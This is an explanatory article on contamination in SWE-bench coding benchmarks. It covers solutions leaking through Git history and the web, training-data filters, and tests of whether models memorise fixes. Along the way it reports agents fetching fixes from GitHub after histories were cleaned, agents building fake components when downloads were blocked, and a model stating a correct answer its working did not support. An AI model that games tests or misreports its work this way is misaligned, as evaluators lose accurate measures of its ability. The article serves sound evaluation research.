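The standard defense against leaks from the history is to replace it with a single commit containing only the code from before the fix. This also removes older commits, which a programmer might legitimately consult to find out when a bug appeared. An evaluator can keep those by deleting only the later commits, as Epoch AI does, but then has to make sure the deleted commits can't still be reached.

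CAIS moves the original Git history to a hidden folder in the container and restores it for the final tests. An agent could in principle find the folder, so deleting the history outright is safer. CAIS acknowledges that more powerful models may find ways around its fixes.

Agents that can no longer find solutions in the repository's history may look for them on the web. *Avalon-M1* reports that after the developers cleaned the history of one set of training tasks, agents fetched the project or the pull request's code changes from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions audited. Evaluators therefore have to block both routes, and they differ in how tightly they restrict network access.

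CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses, but the agent can still reach copies of the projects on other sites. Cursor blocks everything except the registries where programmers download software packages. This is much stricter, but registries also carry later releases of the benchmark's projects, which include the fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* allows the agent to contact only the server that runs the model. It also turns off any web search that a scaffold runs outside the container, because the block would have no effect there.

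Under strict limits, agents can't open the screenshots or links that some issues contain. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this limitation because it considers leaks a more serious risk. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one, which worked in their own container. The evaluators caught this by applying each patch to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there.

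Evaluators can also review transcripts after the run, most simply by searching for forbidden commands. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* counts a successful attempt as a failure if the agent used either of two commands that display the project's history and the scaffold couldn't disable them. This rule penalizes an agent that only read old commits, and it misses one that found the existing fix by other means.

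An AI auditor that reads the whole transcript can make finer distinctions. Cursor's auditor didn't know whether each attempt had passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgement. But transcript review can't reliably detect a fix that the model remembered, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* states that its restrictions don't address memorization.

### Keeping solutions out of training data

Developers try to remove benchmark material from their data before training. Anthropic describes three filters in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. One deletes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, which suits multiple-choice tests. Another looks for longer passages shared with a benchmark, and the third looks for special markers.

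The filter for longer passages splits every document and every benchmark into all possible sequences of 20 consecutive tokens. Anthropic drops a document if more than 40% of its sequences overlap with those of any benchmark. A text of $n$ tokens contains $n-19$ such sequences, and each token belongs to as many as 20 of them, so changing one token can remove up to 20 matches. If someone copies a 1,000-token benchmark text and changes every 33rd token, 30 in all, only 390 of the 981 sequences still match, which is 39.8% and just under the threshold. Paraphrasing a text or renaming the variables in a program usually changes many more tokens than that.

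Anthropic found such failures in practice, although its example comes from mathematics. Opus 4.5 was answering a question from the AIME, an American school competition, that asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. The model mistakenly arrived at 27,903 and 32,768, which add up to 60,671, but wrote that the sum was 237, the correct answer. Anthropic then found that rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by other models had survived its filters.

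Better text matching would solve only part of the problem for SWE-bench. A current copy of Django contains the fixes but isn't a copy of the benchmark, so a filter that looks for benchmark documents is unlikely to remove it. To keep the fixes out, a model developer would have to discard later versions of 12 widely used projects, along with their release notes and every copy that other programmers have made. The resulting model would know less about current software, which few customers would want. So it isn't surprising that Anthropic still saw signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro when it tested Mythos Preview, despite filtering its training data.

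A canary string is unique text that benchmark creators put in their files so that model developers can find and exclude them. It works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the files leaves it in. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that several leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, an earlier benchmark. Anthropic says it filtered out documents containing that string before training Opus 4.5, so some copies must have got through. This doesn't prove the model saw the benchmark itself, because people also quote the string in blog posts about evaluation. SWE-bench's creators can add a canary string to their own dataset but not to Django's code.

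OpenAI also recommends that authors protect their datasets with passwords. This should stop automated collection by companies that respect such barriers, and Anthropic says its web crawler doesn't access password-protected pages. But the protection fails if anyone unlocks the files and posts them elsewhere. A password is most useful for new tasks whose solutions have never been public. For a benchmark built from public pull requests, it can hide the list of tasks but not the fixes.

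SWE-bench Pro relies partly on copyright law to keep its public tasks out of training data. The tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. In Scale AI's 2025 announcement of the benchmark, the Scale Research Team reasoned that the legal complications made developers very likely to leave such code out of their training data. The code is still just as easy to download, so this protection depends on developers choosing not to use it.

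The prediction seems only partly right. OpenAI found contamination in Pro, but it was much rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory. The licenses may be part of the reason, but models may also have memorized less of these projects because fewer people copy and discuss them. Pro's 276 tasks from companies' private code are better protected, since a model developer can't train on code it has never had.

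The remaining option is to use only issues fixed after the model's training data ends. Each new model has a later cutoff, so the benchmark regularly needs new tasks. The date of the fix can also mislead, because users may have discussed the bug and proposed a solution months before anyone merged it. A developer's stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, while later stages use newer material. A recent date also doesn't prevent run-time leakage, because the fix is online as soon as the maintainers merge it.

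## Testing whether a model remembers the tasks

The surest way to check a model for contamination is to search its training data. Researchers who searched the public training data of StarCoder, an open model, found duplicates of 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, as cited in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025).

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outside researchers have to question the models instead. The researchers withhold information needed to solve a task, such as the code, and ask for an answer that depends on it. Because a model could guess correctly, they also ask the same question about control tasks, which should be just as easy to guess but which the model is less likely to have seen.

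Suppose a model remembers the answer for a share $m$ of the benchmark's tasks and guesses correctly on a share $g$ of the rest. Its success rate $s$ is then

$$
s = m + (1-m)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.
$$

The success rate on the control tasks estimates $g$. The formula overstates memory if the controls are harder to guess than the benchmark tasks, and understates it if the model also remembers some of the controls.

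### Naming the faulty file

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) used three tests of this kind on models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2024 and May 2025. The figures are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all of these, but the tests show what such evidence can and can't establish.

In the first test, ten models received only the project's name and the text of an issue, and had to give the path of a file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. Some issues reveal the path, so the researchers also calculated the results without issues that contain a file path or an import statement. This removed 27% of the tasks in Verified and between 21% and 26% of each control set in the table. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3.

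| Task set | Tasks | o3, all issues | o3, issues that don't mention a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Newer tasks from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Tasks from seven other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

With the newer tasks as controls, the formula gives $m \approx 0.41$, which suggests that o3 remembered the right file for about two in five of the tasks in Verified. Leaving out the issues that mention a path hardly changes the estimate.

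That estimate is probably too high, because the controls differ in difficulty. OpenAI's reviewers had removed tasks with vague descriptions from Verified, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. The 200 other SWE-bench tasks lack this advantage because none of them are in Verified. Comparing those with the newer tasks lowers the estimate to about a quarter. All ten models did better on these 200 tasks than on the newer ones, by 9 to 19 points, so the gap is unlikely to be specific to one model.

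A model can also work out a file name without having seen the fix. One Django issue is about `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and anyone who knows Django well knows that `ModelBackend` is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. A comparison with newer tasks from the same projects should control for most of this, because the same knowledge helps with new Django issues, but a model may know a project's older layout better than its current one.

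Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember individual tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Their data support the claim of bias only weakly. If familiarity with those projects were a large advantage, models should do better on newer tasks from them than on tasks from other popular projects. Four of the ten models did better, four did worse and two did equally well.

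Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their controls included 109 tasks from January 2025 in SWE-rebench, a benchmark whose makers keep adding new tasks. Given only the issue text, the models named at least one correct file for 71–73% of Verified tasks but only 35–39% of the January tasks. When the prompt also listed the project's files, they succeeded on 82–84% of Verified tasks and 82–87% of the January tasks.

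The files to change were no harder to find in the January tasks for a solver who could see the file names, which answers the objection about difficulty in this case. But the result also suggests that the models' advantage on Verified came mostly from knowing those names, which would be familiarity with the repositories rather than memorization.

The researchers go further and conclude that the models had probably seen the tasks themselves. They point out that the gap persisted when a model had to name every file in the gold patch. Even with the list of files, the models named them all for 73–76% of the Verified tasks and about 44% of the January tasks. However, the study doesn't adjust for the number of files each fix changes, and naming them all is harder when a fix changes more files.

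### Rewriting and continuing code

For their second test, Liang and colleagues deleted every function that the gold patch changes and asked a model to write the functions again. The prompt included the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, but not their parameters or documentation. The researchers then measured how much of the model's text matched the fixed version exactly. Let $c_{\hat f}(s)$ be the number of times a sequence $s$ of five consecutive tokens occurs in the model's function $\hat f$, and $c_f(s)$ the number of times it occurs in the real function $f$. The overlap is

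$$
\text{overlap}_5(\hat f, f) = \frac{\sum_s \min\!\big(c_{\hat f}(s),\, c_f(s)\big)}{\sum_s c_{\hat f}(s)} .
$$

Small differences lower this figure a lot. Suppose the real function contains the line `if username is None or password is None:` and the model writes `email` instead of `password`. If each word and the colon count as one token, the line has nine tokens and five sequences of five. Four of those sequences include the changed word, so the overlap is 20%. A correct function that someone writes independently will often have a low overlap with the original, so a high overlap is suspicious.

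Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, 34.9% on Verified. Its overlap was 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on tasks from other projects. At the other extreme, o3-mini had 3.6% on Verified.

Much of this overlap would be no use to an agent. A bug fix usually changes a few lines of a function and leaves the rest alone, so a model that remembers only the old, faulty function will also match most of the new one. An agent doesn't need that memory because it can read the old function in the repository. The researchers therefore also calculated

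$$
\Delta_5 = \text{overlap}_5(\hat f, f_{\text{fixed}}) - \text{overlap}_5(\hat f, f_{\text{buggy}}),
$$

which is positive when the model's text is closer to the fixed version. On Verified it was about 3 to 6 points for the four Claude models, a small part of their total overlap. A model that follows the issue's instructions should also end up closer to the fix, so even those few points aren't all memory. On the newer tasks, though, six of the eight models in this test wrote code closer to the faulty version. That contrast is some evidence that the models remembered parts of the older fixes.

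In the third test, the researchers gave each model the lines of code just before each place that the gold patch changes, without the issue text, and had it continue the code. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

Exact reproduction without any description of the bug may not show that a model remembers a patch, though it seems the most direct evidence of the three. The researchers report no control tasks for this test, and a passage can be a single line that is easy to predict from the preceding code. A patch also counts as reproduced if the model matches just one of its passages. Among the Claude models, the rate rose from 12.1% for 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for 4 Opus, which could mean that the newer models remembered more or that they were better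 at predicting code.

Even a long exact match doesn't show that a particular document was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained small language models and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete exactly when given the first. They deleted those passages from the data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, mostly because near-copies remained in the data or because the text followed a simple pattern, such as counting. When they used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the retrained model completed only about 1%. Similarly, a model that continues Django's code exactly may have learned it from one of the many other copies of Django, without ever seeing SWE-bench's own files.

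In a general version of the continuation test, the tester gives the model the same opening several times and measures how closely its answers match the rest of the text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) classifies a text as part of the training data if the combined similarity exceeds a threshold. Repetition makes the result depend less on any single answer, but the tester still needs texts the model hasn't seen to choose a sensible threshold.

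### Asking a model for the patch

In OpenAI's February 2026 audit, GPT-5 questioned three target models about the tasks in Verified: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get details of the task out of a target model. It could change the target's instructions, reword its question or supply the first words of the answer, adapting its approach after each reply.

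GPT-5 had the answers, so its questions could have given them away. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply added, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the cases rated "strong", and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

One of those examples comes from the astronomy library Astropy. GPT-5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 the task's ID and said the issue was about stopping an automatic conversion of one kind of data array. It asked for the file and function that contained the relevant condition, the comment above it, and the code beneath the comment. Opus 4.5 named the correct file and function and quoted the two-line comment and the four lines of code exactly.

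Opus 4.5's answer certainly shows memory, but the gold patch for this task only deletes code, and everything the model quoted is in the deleted code. That code was in the old version of Astropy, which an agent can read during the task. A model that had learned the old code but never seen the fix could have given the same answer, because the question described what the fix was meant to stop.

GPT-5.2's recalled patch for django-11451, the login bug from the previous section, is better evidence. The hint mentioned only a missing username, but the model's patch also checked for a missing password, as the human fix does. The new lines weren't in the old code either.

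OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. It didn't publish the share of tasks affected, and it describes no control tasks. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, which provides a rough comparison. A better check would be to run the 15 turns on issues fixed after the target models' training ended. Any "strong" ratings on those tasks would have to come from guessing or from hints in the questions, so they would show how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

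Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, do report rates. They tested each model's recall before measuring how it performed on rewritten versions of the projects, an experiment that the next section covers. Human experts split each issue into pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. The model first saw only the task's ID and a few general pieces. After each reply, the experts compared it with the hidden solution and decided whether to reveal more or to ask for more detail. They counted only information that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt, and sorted the results into four categories:

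- no valid recall
- recall of the affected files, functions or other named parts of the code
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of the patch itself, the changed lines or details of the tests

Every model tested showed clear signs of recalling more than 65% of the tasks in Verified, and for each model more than 18% of the tasks reached the last category. The first figure is hard to interpret because it includes file names. In the earlier test by Liang and colleagues, models named the right file for around half of the newer tasks, so a similar share of this 65% could be guesswork. The 18%, about 90 tasks, is more informative, but some patches are short enough to guess from the issue's description of the problem. The experts also knew the solution when they judged the replies and decided when to continue. The study describes no control tasks that the models couldn't have seen, which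 would show how often the procedure finds recall by mistake.

Both studies gave the models the task IDs, which identify the benchmark and the exact pull request. An agent can attempt a task without seeing its ID, so it may not recall details that only the ID would prompt.

### Solving the same task five times

The tests so far require a model to recall something. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, instead has the model solve the same task several times, each in a new conversation with no record of the others. Song assumes that the model's patches will vary if it works out a solution each time, but not if it remembers one. Answers can differ between runs even at temperature zero, as an earlier section explained.

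Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the issue text for nine tasks from Verified and collected five patches for each. Let $d$ be the diversity of the five patches, from 0 for identical patches upwards, $\bar g$ their average similarity to the gold patch, and $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of that similarity. The contamination score is

$$
CS = 0.5\,\bar g + 0.3\,(1-d) + 0.2\,(1-\sigma_g),
$$

and Song treats a score of at least 0.6 as a sign of contamination.

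For the login bug, all five patches were identical to the gold patch, which gives the maximum score of 1. For the username bug, the five patches were identical to each other and very similar to the gold patch, for a score of 0.956. In both cases the model wrote the patch in about five seconds, without any analysis. The patches applied correctly and passed the tests although the model hadn't seen the repository, so it must have known the text of the surrounding code from the issue or from memory.

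On the Astropy task that Opus 4.5 had seemed to remember, Opus 4.6 analyzed the problem and wrote five different patches, none of which passed the tests. It scored 0.509. Song concludes that the earlier label was a false positive for this model and that contamination has to be checked separately for each model and task.

Song reports perfect separation between contaminated tasks and tasks the model had reasoned about, but the separation isn't perfect with the original groups, which Song changed based on how the model behaved in the experiment. The Astropy task was originally among the suspected cases. Another task was originally an example of faulty tests, and Song moved it to the contaminated group because the model kept writing almost the same patch. That patch wasn't similar to the gold patch and didn't work. Song suggests that the model had memorized a different solution, but it might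 just have made the same mistake each time.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Song picked control tasks that fewer than half of the systems on public leaderboards had solved, whereas the username bug is among the easiest in SWE-bench and its issue supplies a replacement pattern. A short, obvious fix leaves little room for variety and takes little time to write, whether or not the model remembers it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several issues in Verified that describe the gold patch exactly, including the files to change. Five attempts at such a task might well agree even if the model didn't remember the fix. To tell whether a model remembers a task or just finds it easy, the test would need equally easy tasks from after the model's training cutoff, and many more than nine tasks overall.

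### When a model recalls nothing

A model may have trained on the tasks even if it doesn't recall them in these tests. The tester may not have found the right prompt, which is why OpenAI let GPT-5 try 15 times. The model may also have learned from its training data how to solve a problem, yet be unable to reproduce the text.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on half of the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. It scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a version trained only on other questions. Several of the ten detection methods they tried could partly distinguish the benchmark questions used in training from the others. The best method ranked a question used in training above an unused one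 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then gave both versions a short period of reinforcement learning on unrelated questions. All ten detection methods became less accurate, and they kept getting worse as this training continued. The contaminated model still scored 45.5%, five points above the clean one. When they instead contaminated a model that had already finished its reasoning training, most methods did little better than chance.

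Most of these methods analyze the probability a model assigns to a text instead of prompting it to recite a patch, and the experiment didn't involve programming agents. But developers commonly train agents with reinforcement learning, so the same effect could hide contamination in them. SWE-bench Pro may therefore be contaminated even though OpenAI failed to get a complete gold patch for it from any model.

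### Whether agents use what they remember

A model that can recite a patch does not necessarily pass the task because of that memory. An agent with access to the repository may solve the problem by reading the code instead. OpenAI's example of GPT-5.2 and the `edit_only` parameter is unusual because the model's written reasoning showed it using remembered information during an attempt.

Evaluators can look for similar evidence in the code that agents write during ordinary runs. *E2E-SWE* (2026) does this for 186 tasks in which agents build a whole program from a written specification. The original programs are public, so the researchers measured what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code also appears in the original. Three models exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 tasks each, while eight other models never did. All eleven worked from the same specifications, so those alone can't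 explain the difference, and memory is a likely cause. This method suits long programs better than SWE-bench, where a fix of a few lines may match the gold patch even if the model doesn't remember it.

Matching text doesn't show whether an agent would have failed without the memory. An evaluator can test this by changing the task so that the memory no longer helps and checking whether the agent still passes.

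## Estimating how many points familiarity adds

A model's score is inflated by the number of points it would lose if it had no memory of the tasks but kept all its other abilities. Counting the tasks whose fixes it has memorized doesn't measure this, because the model might have solved some of them anyway.

Let $m$ be the share of tasks that a model remembers, $p_1$ its success rate on those tasks, and $p_0$ the success rate it would have on the same tasks without the memory. The inflation is

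$$
I = m\,(p_1 - p_0).
$$

The recall test by Chen and colleagues found memory of the patch or the tests for about 18% of tasks. Suppose a model remembers that share of the tasks and solves 95% of them. If it would have solved 70% of them without memory, memory adds 0.18 × 25, or 4.5 points, to its overall score. If it would have solved 90% anyway, memory adds only 0.9 points. Memory adds most on tasks whose tests require a name the task doesn't state, because $p_0$ is close to zero there.

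The same formula applies to repository familiarity, which usually affects a larger share of tasks but has a smaller effect on each. If knowing the projects well raises a model's success rate by 3 points on 80% of the tasks, it adds 2.4 points to the score.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe $p_0$. An evaluator might be tempted to replace it with $q$, the model's success rate on the tasks it doesn't remember. If the model solves 95% of the remembered tasks and 60% of the others, the inflation appears to be 0.18 × 35, or 6.3 points. But the 35-point gap has two parts:

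$$
p_1 - q = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_0 - q).
$$

The first part is the effect of memory, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. Remembered tasks are probably easier on average, since a two-line fix is easier both to memorize and to write. If $p_0$ is 70%, memory accounts for 25 of the 35 points and easier tasks for the other 10. If the model would have solved 95% of the remembered tasks without memory, the true inflation would be zero, but the calculation would still give 6.3 points.

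The cleanest way to measure how much familiarity adds to a model's score would be to retrain the model without the benchmark tasks, but only its developer could do that, and it would be very expensive. Outside researchers instead disguise the tasks so that memory is less useful, or compare the model's benchmark score with its score on tasks too new to be in its training data.

### Disguising a familiar repository

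Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a tool that changes how a SWE-bench task looks without changing the bug. They tested the tool's four steps separately and together.

1. A language model rewords the issue. A second model checks that the new version still contains every requirement, and an engineer reviews it.
2. The tool renames the project's files, functions and classes. It splits each name into parts and replaces them consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names too. The real files keep their names. The tool translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands back.
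3. The tool shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as Python allows. A class still has to come after any class it builds on, for example.
4. An AI agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

To save computing time, the last two steps change only files or passages that the gold patch changes, so the rest of the project keeps its familiar order and style.

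To check that the tasks were still the same, reviewers inspected 100 random tasks for each step and confirmed that the original and changed versions gave the agent equivalent information. The researchers also ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code, and kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still caught the bug. Many of SWE-bench's tests are weak, so a rewrite could still have changed behaviour they don't cover.

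Each agent attempted three differently disguised versions of every task, and the researchers averaged the results. All models ran in mini-swe-agent with a limit of 250 actions per task. The table shows the resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Original | Reworded issue | Renamed code | Reordered code | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
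| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not run | not run | not run | not run | 42.3% |

With all four steps applied, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect on every model tested with the steps applied separately. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four steps together.

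Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. That drop equals about 43 tasks. If the disguise had not lowered the model's score on the other 200 tasks, its drop on the whole benchmark would have been 8.6 points, similar to the other models' drops.

Rewording the issue made no difference to two of the three models. This suggests that they don't need the exact wording to recognize a task, although a paraphrase still describes the same bug and could prompt the same memory. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), changes the issues more drastically by rewriting them as requests that a developer might type to a chat assistant. This makes the benchmark more like everyday use, but it is a poor way to isolate memory because people tend to include less detail in chat messages than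 in formal bug reports, so an agent may fail because it has less information.

### What the agents did differently

The agents took about twice as many actions on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 actions per task to 20, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's rose from 46 to 100. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions were for finding and understanding the code, and the rest were for editing and testing.

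In django-11999, a user complains that Django's automatically generated methods, with names like `get_FOO_display`, overwrite ones they defined themselves. In the original repository, the agent searched Django's `models` folder for that pattern, found the responsible line at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the pattern was `render_%s_label` and the folders had unfamiliar names. The agent took 217 actions to reach the same patch, which included listing files, searching the code and tests, reading configuration files and setting up a small reproduction of the bug.

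That run came close to the limit of 250 actions. DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 actions on the disguised tasks, so some of its longer runs may have reached the limit. Any such failures would count towards the drop, even though the agent might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Chen and colleagues used default settings throughout, which may also have made some models look more dependent on familiar code than they need to be. GPT 5.1 may have done little reasoning under these settings. It scored only 44.6% on the original tasks, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, measured the older GPT-5 at 65.0% in the same scaffold. An agent can make up for unfamiliar names by exploring more, which may be why DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which explored the most of the three models tested on all 500 tasks, lost the fewest points.

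### A control that is too small

Disguising a repository could lower scores simply by making the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied the full disguise to 110 tasks from March 2026, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model couldn't have memorized these fixes, so lost familiarity couldn't explain a drop in its score. It scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, and the researchers conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder.

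The result is much weaker evidence than the identical percentages suggest. A score of 17.27% is 19 tasks out of 110, with a standard error of

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.1727 \times 0.8273}{110}} \approx 0.036,
$$

or 3.6 points. On Verified, the disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini about 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss on the control tasks would be 4.1 points, or four or five tasks, which is hardly more than one standard error. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect of the size it was looking for.

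The control tasks were also much harder for the model. It failed more than four in five of them in their original form, so the disguise could lower its score only on the few it had solved. Those may have been small fixes that needed little searching.

The number of actions is better evidence. On the control tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose by 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1 actions, compared with 76% on Verified. If the new names were just confusing, they should have slowed the agent in any project. The researchers also found that the extra effort was greater in old, widely used projects, which models are more likely to know from training. But these projects also tend to be large, and an agent needs helpful names more in a large project.

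Nebius, the company behind SWE-rebench, offers 860 of the benchmark's tasks in monthly sets, which could provide a larger control. Only tasks from after a model's training cutoff could serve as controls, but having four times as many would halve the standard error. The controls should also include tasks that the model solves about as often as those in Verified, so that a similar drop would be visible.

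### Lost memory or lost meaning

Names in code can help a model recognize a project it saw in training, and they also help it understand what the code is for, so renaming interferes with both.

There is evidence that names in code can trigger memory. *When Names Disappear* (2025) changed the inputs to programs and asked models to predict the outputs. The models sometimes gave the correct output for the original input, which suggests that they were remembering an answer. This happened much less, and often not at all, when the names in the code were disguised.

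But names also help with code that a model has to work out for itself. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested how well language models recognize standard algorithms. When the names were replaced with random ones, the share of algorithms that the models found fell by 4 to 5 points. The models were also less likely to report an algorithm that wasn't there, perhaps because some of the original names were misleading.

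SchrodingerRepo's replacement names could hurt an agent's performance more than random ones would. For example, `QuerySet`, a set of results from a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, which sounds like part of an accounting program. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier research in which misleading names harmed code analysis more than random strings did, because they suggested the wrong meaning to the model. That research used much older and smaller models than today's, so the effect on current agents may be weaker.

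Scores can also fall a long way when researchers aren't trying to remove the effect of memory. Li and colleagues wanted to know how well agents reason across several files, so they made the code in Verified harder to follow without changing what it does. They routed each import (the line that gives one file access to another's code) through a chain of four extra files. They also moved the file that needed fixing, placed convincing fakes nearby, and put hard-coded values in separate data files.

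The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, a larger drop than any in the SchrodingerRepo study. The agents read an average of 13.2 files per task, up from 4.8. Some of the drop could come from memory, because a model that remembers where the fix belongs would look in the wrong place. But fake files and long import chains would probably also slow down a programmer who had never seen the project.

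A better experiment would replace names with equally informative ones. Renaming `QuerySet` to `LookupResults`, for example, would remove the familiar name but still indicate what the class does. A drop in score would then be much stronger evidence of memory. It would also help to compare the drop on tasks the model could recall with the drop on equally difficult tasks it couldn't.

Disguising a repository this way can't remove everything a model might remember. The username bug from the first section depends on a pattern of symbols, `^[\w.@+-]+$`, that contains no project names to replace. A model could recognize the pattern and recall the fix even if every file and class around it had a new name. The drops in the SchrodingerRepo study could therefore overestimate inflation because of lost meaning, or underestimate it because of remaining memory.

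Whether to subtract the points that familiarity adds depends on where the agent will be used. If a team works on Django, an agent's knowledge of Django is an advantage, and subtracting those points would understate how useful the agent will be. That knowledge helps little with a company's private code, so the lower score may be a better guide there.

### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If a model does worse on tasks from after its training cutoff, one possible reason is that it remembers the older tasks. Comparing its scores on old and new tasks requires no changes to the code, but it works only if the two sets are equally difficult.

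In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 tasks from issues created between January 2024 and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run in the OpenHands scaffold with the same settings on both sets, scored 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% on the newer tasks. The researchers suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench, meaning that developers have tuned them to its particular tasks and projects.

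Most of that 24-point gap could be due to difficulty. The human fixes in the newer set change an average of 103 lines across 3.3 files, although a few very large fixes raise the average and the median is 24 lines. Fixes in Verified average about 13 lines, leaving out its three longest tasks. The agent solved 48% of the newer tasks whose fixes changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fixes changed more than 100 lines or at least three files. Engineers also removed unclear tasks from Verified, whereas software selected the newer ones.

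Comparisons within the newer set avoid some of these problems. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the other 1,103. The standard error of that 4.1-point difference is about 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. But the SWE-bench projects are more than three times as large on average, which should have made their tasks harder. The difference is therefore weak evidence that familiarity with the projects helps.

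Zhang and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the quarter in which each issue was reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have seen many of the fixes from 2024 but few, if any, from 2025. Its success rate was slightly lower on issues from the end of 2024 and recovered on those from early 2025, with no clear trend. Having a fix online for a few months before training therefore seems to have made little difference. But Verified's fixes have had years to spread to other copies of the code, so a model may remember them much better.

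### Two versions of the same model

An evaluator can partly correct for the difference in difficulty between two sets of tasks by comparing how far apart two models score on each set. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tested the December 2024 and March 2025 releases of DeepSeek-V3. The March release scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified (39.7% against 35.2%) but 0.6 points lower on new tasks from March and April 2025 (21.3% against 21.9%).

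If the March release were better at fixing bugs in general, it should have improved on both sets. Its score changes on the two sets differ by 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 from variation between runs. This difference estimates how much more inflated the March release's score is than the earlier release's. The total inflation could be larger, since both releases may have trained on material from SWE-bench.

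Another possible explanation is that the March release improved mainly on easier tasks, which are more common in Verified. The release also gained 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025, which its training data could have included, but that gain is small enough to be chance. The standard errors here don't account for the choice of tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The table makes the same comparison for more recent models. It sets the Verified scores that Li and colleagues measured beside the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard's results on 57 new tasks from February 2026.

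| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, February 2026 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 78.2% | 51.9% | 26.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 60.7% | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 62.3% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 60.9% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 54.4% | 14.8 |

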